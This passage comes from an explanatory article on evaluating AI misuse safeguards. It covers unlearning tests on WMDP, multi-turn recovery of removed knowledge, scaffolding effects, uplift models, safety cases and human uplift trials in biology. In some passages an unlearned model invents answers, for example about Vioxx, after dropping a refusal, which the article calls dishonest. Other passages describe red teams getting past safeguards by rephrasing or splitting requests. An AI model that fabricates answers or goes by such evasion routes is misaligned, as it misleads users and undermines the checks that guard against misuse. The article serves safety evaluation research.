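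Representation misdirection had the opposite result. Accuracy fell close to chance, but the model refused only 1.4% of the open-ended questions. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, it made up a description. A tester who counted refusals would have preferred the first model, even though it retained the knowledge.

Gu and colleagues also asked a mild follow-up question after each refusal and calculated

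share refused twice = share refused at first × share of those refused again

In the paper that introduced ReVa, a model that had already undergone representation misdirection was trained to say "I don't know". It refused 63.4% of the questions at first but only 26.2% both at first and on the follow-up, so about 41% of its refusals survived the follow-up. ReVa pushes the activations on hazardous text toward a direction taken from the model's own refusals instead of a random one. With ReVa, the model refused 60.9% of the questions at first and 45.4% both times.

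The model had lost most of its measured knowledge before it learned to refuse, so when it abandoned a refusal after the follow-up, its answer was probably invented rather than leaked. Gu and colleagues count this as dishonest. An invented answer may be no more useful than a refusal to someone trying to build a weapon, but it is clearly worse than a refusal for a patient asking about a painkiller.

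In another test, Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. Models trained with gradient ascent or negative preference optimization chose it very often. The researchers then changed its text to "I like the weather in California", and the models kept choosing it. When the options were in random order, the model trained with negative preference optimization chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather 17.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. These models had mostly been choosing the last letter, but without the weather option the test would have counted this as admitting ignorance.

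### Testing single questions and deploying conversations

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested what happens when users question a chatbot's answers. They used three methods to remove WMDP's biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B, asked the models the multiple-choice questions, and then followed up. In one version, they asked the model to reconsider without hinting whether its answer was right. In another, they told the model its answer was wrong and ruled out that option.

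These are some of the results for Llama, in percent. The last two columns are for MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge.

| Method | Biology: first answer | Biology: after reconsidering | Biology: second try, wrong option ruled out | MMLU: single question | MMLU: after a conversation about hazardous biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 67.5 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
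| Negative preference optimization with a retain set | 25.4 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| Representation misdirection | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 | 55.2 | 23.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Asking the model to reconsider is the cleanest test because it gives the model no information. After negative preference optimization, this request roughly doubled the model's accuracy. The third column covers only the questions that each model first got wrong. The original model scores lower there than two of the unlearned models because the questions it got wrong were harder.

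Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization had also wrecked the models' general knowledge, as the MMLU scores show. No developer would release such a model. Much of the recovered performance may also have been the ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all. A score of exactly 24.67% recurs in the biology results for both models and all three methods, which suggests this because it would happen if a model gave the same letter every time. The experiment is good evidence that a model that scores at chance can still have a lot of knowledge, but much weaker evidence about how a carefully tuned version of either method would hold up.

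Representation misdirection withstood the follow-ups. Pan and Wang suspect this reflects rigidity more than forgetting, since Llama changed only 17.6% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. But ruling out the first answer forced the model to choose another, and it still did little better than guessing. So the follow-ups failed to recover the knowledge, although the 2024 note on this method suggests that some of it remained in the model.

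The last column shows a different failure. When the conversation already included a few questions about hazardous biology, the same model's MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 23.0%, which is below chance. After a conversation about sociology, it rose to 60.9%. Zephyr's score also collapsed after the biology questions. A student who asked about a virus and then about the French Revolution might get a useless answer to the second question. The usual test of retained knowledge can't detect this because it asks each question in a new conversation. The cause may be the same as for failures on single trigger words and on queries that mix forgotten and retained topics.

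A conversation can still be too small a unit, which is why benchmarks for stateful defenses follow a user across several.

### Testing a model and deploying a system

Companies often put a model inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools, splits up its work or has a second copy check its answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, questions from tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, both directly and in three scaffolds. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analyzed 60,112 of them. The numbers here are from the paper, which revised several figures in an earlier forum post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*.

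Two of the scaffolds, one that let the model reason in steps with simple tools and one that added a critic, changed the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point on average. The third, *map-reduce*, splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call, and combines the results. It lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%.

Some of that drop came from the test. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, the calls that worked on the parts almost never received the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none for a fifth, Llama 4. A company that saw only the drop might have concluded that the scaffold had weakened the model's safety training.

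The format also mattered without map-reduce. On matched questions, five models avoided flattery 33.7% of the time when they chose from options and 53.3% of the time when they answered in their own words. GPT-5.2 did best on multiple choice, and Opus 4.6 did best on open-ended questions. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a program read the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones. The forum post reported a corresponding gap of 16.2 points for bias, which has since been revised to 4.8.

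Averages over models hid even larger effects. Map-reduce changed the average flattery score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 got worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 got better by 18.8. Averages over questions also hid the effects of the critic, which was instructed to look for bias and other problems. It raised accuracy slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, on bias questions where the passage doesn't contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on those where the passage does.

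None of these tests involved dangerous capabilities, and the scaffolds were simpler than commercial ones, so it's uncertain how large the effects would be in a weapons-related test of a real product. The open-book test of filtered models suggests they could be large, because supplying one passage undid most of the measured effect of filtering.

### Reporting only the score with safeguards on

When a tester sends harmful requests to a finished model, the result combines what the model can do with what its safeguards let through. Suppose one model could complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks but refuses 95% of the requests, regardless of the task. It will complete 3% of them, the same score as a second model that never refuses but can complete only 3%. If someone finds a way around the refusals, the first model will complete 60% of the tasks and the second still only 3%.

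In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI therefore argue that companies should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. The first set shows how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model's parameters, and the second shows whether the safeguards work. They surveyed company reports in 2025 and found that most companies published only one of the two.

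They illustrated the argument with four models that are now outdated. They estimated the models' knowledge with WMDP's chemistry questions, which are mild enough not to set off refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Dangerous requests complied with |
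|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

The model o1 has chemistry scores like GPT-4o's and compliance rates like Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Together, these results make o1 look like a knowledgeable model whose safety depends heavily on its refusals, which neither result shows alone. Its developer therefore has more reason to protect the parameters and watch for jailbreaks.

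Bowen and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the quiz in place of that measurement. Publishing both results also doesn't change the unit of evaluation. A quiz given before safeguards are added still counts facts, and a compliance rate counts requests, including any the model answered badly. For some safeguards, getting a "before" result takes extra work. A developer can test a model before refusal training, but measuring the effect of data filtering requires training a second model on the unfiltered text, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

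### Missing a real improvement

A test in the wrong unit can also make a good safeguard look bad. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 39.9%. That is still 15 points above guessing, so the filter seems to have removed only about half of the advantage over guessing. On the 868 robust questions, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 34.7%, and the reduction in that advantage was again about half. In the cloze format, however, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

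One possible explanation is that the filtered models had lost nearly all the relevant facts but could still eliminate unlikely options, even on the questions kept after the first repair. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain their lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice with the format, and each improved by only about two points on the robust questions.

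A developer who had only the original quiz might have abandoned a filter that worked. But the cloze test is harder, so it could miss partial knowledge that is still useful. The filter's real effect is probably between the two results.

### Checking a claimed result

Anyone can check a claim about a safeguard in three steps:

1. Name the unit tested. This includes what the testers counted, how often they asked, and what the model had access to.
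2. Name the unit claimed, which is usually in the title, the abstract or the press release.
3. Write out the inference that joins them, one assumption at a time. For each assumption, ask what result would count against it and whether anyone has looked for that result.

Suppose a developer announces that a model "can no longer help anyone build a biological weapon" because unlearning has reduced its WMDP biology score to 25%. The unit tested is a multiple-choice question, asked once, of a model working alone. The unit claimed is a task that a person completes with the help of a product. The inference needs at least these assumptions:

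| Assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model scores at chance because it doesn't know the answers. | Accuracy rises when testers ask it to reconsider or change the format. |
| It can't work out the missing facts from what it still knows. | It answers questions that depend on those facts. |
| The questions cover everything essential to the task. | Experts name a necessary step that no question is about. |
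| Users can't supply what is missing. | The model does well with a relevant passage or a search tool. |
| The product behaves like the model that the developer tested. | Results change inside a scaffold or over a long conversation. |

The same check works for claims that an intervention failed. If a critic says a filter failed because the model still scores 40%, the first assumption to examine is that a model without the knowledge would have scored 25%.

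An untested assumption may still be true, and sometimes there are good independent reasons to believe it. Without such reasons, developers should claim only what the evidence supports. If the developer in this example has run only the quiz, it should announce only that the model does no better than guessing on WMDP's biology questions when asked them one at a time.

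## Choosing safeguards and tests from the threat

A developer can avoid some of these untested assumptions by starting from the harm and working back to the safeguard and the test. The first step is to write down who might act, what skill and tools they have, and what they would have to do to cause the harm. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe a more specific actor for biology, who has passed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but has no degree in the life sciences, has $7,500 to spend, and wants to cause at least 100 casualties.

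Which safeguards can help depends on the actor. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, while organized groups can act on that information by pooling skills and equipment. Insiders can get around identity checks and monitoring. For example, a rule that gives approved virologists fuller access to a model does not stop one who is malicious.

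The developer then has to find a step where a safeguard could stop the task. The person must be unable to skip that step or complete it without the model, and the safeguard must recognize it without blocking too much else. If a novice can learn a technique from a video, blocking the model from explaining it achieves little. In phishing, the model only has to write an ordinary email, so the email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss act on the delivery instead.

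The threat also determines what to test. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions: whether anyone could use a system for a given harm at all, how well it would work compared with other methods, and whether people actually use it that way. One harmful answer from a jailbroken model is evidence only about the first question.

### From effort to risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause serious harm without safeguards. The developer wants to show that the model with safeguards adds less than a set amount of expected harm. AISI's summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents this as a way to decide how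 strong a safeguard has to be, which can't be determined from a test result alone.

Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that represent the path to harm. A *red team*, people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to as many of the requests as possible. Testers may rephrase a request, split it into parts, and take the requests in any order. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer), then plots, for each tester, the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

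Some safeguards, such as account bans, need a separate test. If the developer kept banning testers' accounts during the main test, the testers would have little time left to look for weaknesses. The developer therefore only notifies them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks.

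So far the testers have counted requests, but the threat is a completed attack. An *uplift model* connects the two. For each scenario s (no model, an unprotected model, or a model with safeguards), the expected yearly harm is

R(s) = a · D · ∫ p_s(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p_s(t) is the probability of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying before they give up. The uplift is R with safeguards minus R with no model. Safeguards enter through the time they cost:

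p_safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests fulfilled, Q is the number of requests a person would make per month with the unprotected model, and E(r) is the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Someone who has had r requests answered is as far along as a user of the unprotected model after the same number of requests, but got there E(r) later, and many people will have given up by then.

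### A small example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage. Of these, 80 give up after two months and 20 after a year. Without a model, the 80 have no chance of success and the 20 each have a 2% chance. With an unprotected model, the first month of work gives no chance of success and each further month adds one percentage point, so the chance is 1% after two months and 11% after a year.

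Each month of work takes 60 requests, and getting each one past the safeguards takes a day, so a month of work takes three months. The 80 people give up with less than a month of work done and have no chance of succeeding. The other 20 finish four months of work in their year and have a 3% chance each, for 0.6 expected successes. Without the model there would have been 0.4, so the uplift is 0.2 successes, or $200 million a year. If the developer's threshold is $500 million, the model passes.

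| Change to the example | Successes with safeguards | Successes with no model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | $200 million |
| Twice as many attempts | 1.2 | 0.8 | $400 million |
| 40 people persist for a year instead of 20 | 1.2 | 0.8 | $400 million |
| Half a day per request | 1.0 | 0.4 | $600 million |
| One month of effort, after which every request gets through | 2.0 | 0.4 | $1.6 billion |
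| No effort needed | 3.0 | 0.4 | $2.6 billion |

Doubling either the number of attempts or the damage doubles the uplift. Halving the time per request triples it and puts the model over the threshold. The uplift changes most depending on whether the effort has to be repeated for each request. A method that takes a month to find but then works for every request makes the uplift eight times as large, even though a month is far longer than a day. That model would be rated very well protected on a test that measured only how hard it is to get a single harmful answer.

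The last row also covers people who can complete the task with harmless-looking requests and so don't have to evade anything. Clymer and colleagues assume that people make the same requests as they would to an unprotected model. The red team may split requests, so the method can reveal this weakness, but only if the testers try splitting them and the request set covers the right path. Expert judgment is the safety case's only evidence for that coverage.

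The most uncertain input is not always the one that changes the answer most. A red team can measure evasion time, but nobody can count would-be attackers. If there were ten times as many attempts, the uplift in the example would be $2 billion. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and concede that some of its assumptions are false. They recommend conservative estimates but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

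The developer also has to keep testing after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is on course to cross the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation of a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attacks still took time to carry out. This reasoning fails for attacks that take only days. Clymer and colleagues also say this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or when there are too many routes to harm for one set of requests to represent.

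### Trials with people

The curves for success with and without a model have to come from somewhere. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that they should come from experiments with human participants. Red-teaming usually ends when harmful content appears, which leaves open whether anyone could have used it, or could have found it with a search engine. They recommend comparing people working with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is

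U = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio is easy to compare across tasks but can mislead about risk. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, though the second adds a hundred times as many successes. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without the model, as a sign of a new capability that needs the highest scrutiny. In a small trial, an infinite ratio can also occur by chance. If the true success rate without the model is 5%, a control group of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no successes.

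The unit a trial tests matters as much as the measure it uses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only internet search. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks on tasks modeled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those with only the internet.

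The models may still have helped. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A pooled estimate put their success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times the rate without models, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later read the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Counting orders therefore made hands-on skill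 look like a bigger barrier than it was. Much of the trouble came from the models' wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about current models.

To test a model before its release, Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only internet search, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then used it to revise the plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing how each had been produced. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field, which was over the study's limit of 10%. But the plans improved enough to count as material uplift only in the radiological field. Amazon then added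 safeguards for that field and reports that the model passed a second test.

An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. This rule makes false alarms rare but real effects easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept more false alarms to miss fewer real effects, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They would also require positive evidence that an effect is small, not just a failure to detect it.

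For ethical reasons, even the most realistic of these trials can test only part of the threat. Nobody may carry out the attack plans, so Gupta and colleagues had to rely on experts' guesses about whether the plans would work. Hong and colleagues used a common laboratory virus as a stand-in and left out the acquisition of materials. An ethics board approved their protocol, and outside advisers authorized publication. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, points out that testers may also need a model without its safeguards. They would then be giving participants a model that the developer would never release.

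Time is another obstacle. Someone who worked on the laboratory trial writes in a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four leading models came out while it was running. The trial covered only novices, and trials with expert teams would be harder to run. Participants may also use models badly. In this trial, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped.

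Smaller trials are quicker but less conclusive. The developers of Beam, a 2026 model, gave 20 people five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model that was already available. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a single participant could substantially change the averages, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, which is a lot to conclude from 20 people. The choice of baseline also matters, because if every developer compares its model with the latest one already available, each release can seem to add very little while the total uplift keeps growing.

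*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, argues that trials should describe how AI changes what people do instead of testing for a yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions explained the failures in the laboratory trial far better than its headline result did. But a developer with a release date eventually needs a yes-or-no answer, and uplift models require numerical inputs.

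### Capability control as a separate goal

In February 2026, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, proposed that developers set some limits without regard to context. Alignment, in their account, means getting a model to follow human intent and values, which depends on the situation, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. *Capability control* means hard limits on what a system may do. Detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, for instance, would be off limits whoever asked. They sort the methods into three layers:

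| Layer | What it acts on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples, such as documents | Has to find nearly everything that teaches the capability |
| Training | Examples of behavior, forget sets, parameters, activation directions | Often suppresses a capability that further training can restore |
| System | Prompts, answers, written reasoning, tool use | Anyone who has the model's parameters can bypass it |

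The layers are meant to control capabilities, but none of these units is a capability. The unit of intervention best matches the unit of threat in the system layer, when an agent has tools. If the harm is an unauthorized bank transfer, a rule that blocks unauthorized transfers acts on the same unit as the threat, and it works whatever the model knows or intends.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining the layers because they fail in different ways. They consider the system layer best suited to cases where a model recombines harmless knowledge into something dangerous. But the benchmark for stateful defenses indicates that a system that checks one message at a time can miss these cases too. Layers also add less protection if they miss the same requests. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts will together stop 99% if their failures are independent, but only 90% if both miss the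 same harmless-looking requests.

One objection is that a perfectly aligned model would refuse whenever it should, so it would need no separate limits. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that a model that judges by context will sometimes misjudge it, and that the most dangerous capabilities need a backstop. Their reply is persuasive where hardly anyone has a legitimate use for the capability, but much less so for dual-use skills such as finding software flaws. They acknowledge this problem but don't resolve it.

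Another objection is that knowledge in large models is too interconnected to remove. One reply is that making a capability harder to obtain is worthwhile even if removal is imperfect, since most attackers have limited resources. The uplift model's example supports this reply, because a delay of one day per request was enough to stop 80 of the 100 people.

Treating capability control as a separate goal makes a developer say what the system must never do, which is a good start on naming the unit of threat. But calling a method capability control doesn't guarantee that it targets that unit. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, count refusal training as capability control, even though it acts on requests.

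### When a smaller unit is good enough

Matching the threat exactly is often impossible and sometimes undesirable. A safeguard that acts on a larger unit usually blocks more legitimate use, as broad biology filters do, or reduces privacy more, as storing conversations does. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer also checks users' identities and reports the worst cases to the authorities. These drawbacks affect everyone, so they are easier to justify for biological weapons than for spam.

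Tests in a small unit also have advantages. A developer can run a quiz on every version of a model, but can't do that with an eight-week trial. Building a good quiz can be expensive (METR puts the cost of one leading biology benchmark at $2.9 million), but rerunning it is cheap. A proxy also does no harm where it tracks the threat, as scores for medical knowledge seem to track medical ability in filtered models.

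Accepting a mismatch therefore depends mainly on whether someone has compared the small unit with a larger one and found that their results rise and fall together. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running a new trial when the prediction crosses a set limit. The post for METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks used in between. Such a comparison goes out of date as models and users improve, and it may not apply to a model that a developer has deliberately changed to lower the score, for instance by unlearning.

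Without a good comparison, a proxy can still be useful if it tends to overstate danger. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the rating of the model's instruction flagged all four fields, including the one with material uplift. A developer could use a test like that to decide what to study further, though in this case it would have saved no work. A test that tends to miss dangers is unsuitable for declaring a model safe, even if it is easy to run.

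The last condition is that the consequences of a mistake must be tolerable. If a company hosts its model and a later trial finds more uplift than the quiz predicted, the company can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But it can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded. A quiz that a recent trial supports may be enough evidence to approve a minor update to a hosted model, but it wouldn't be enough to release a highly capable model's parameters.
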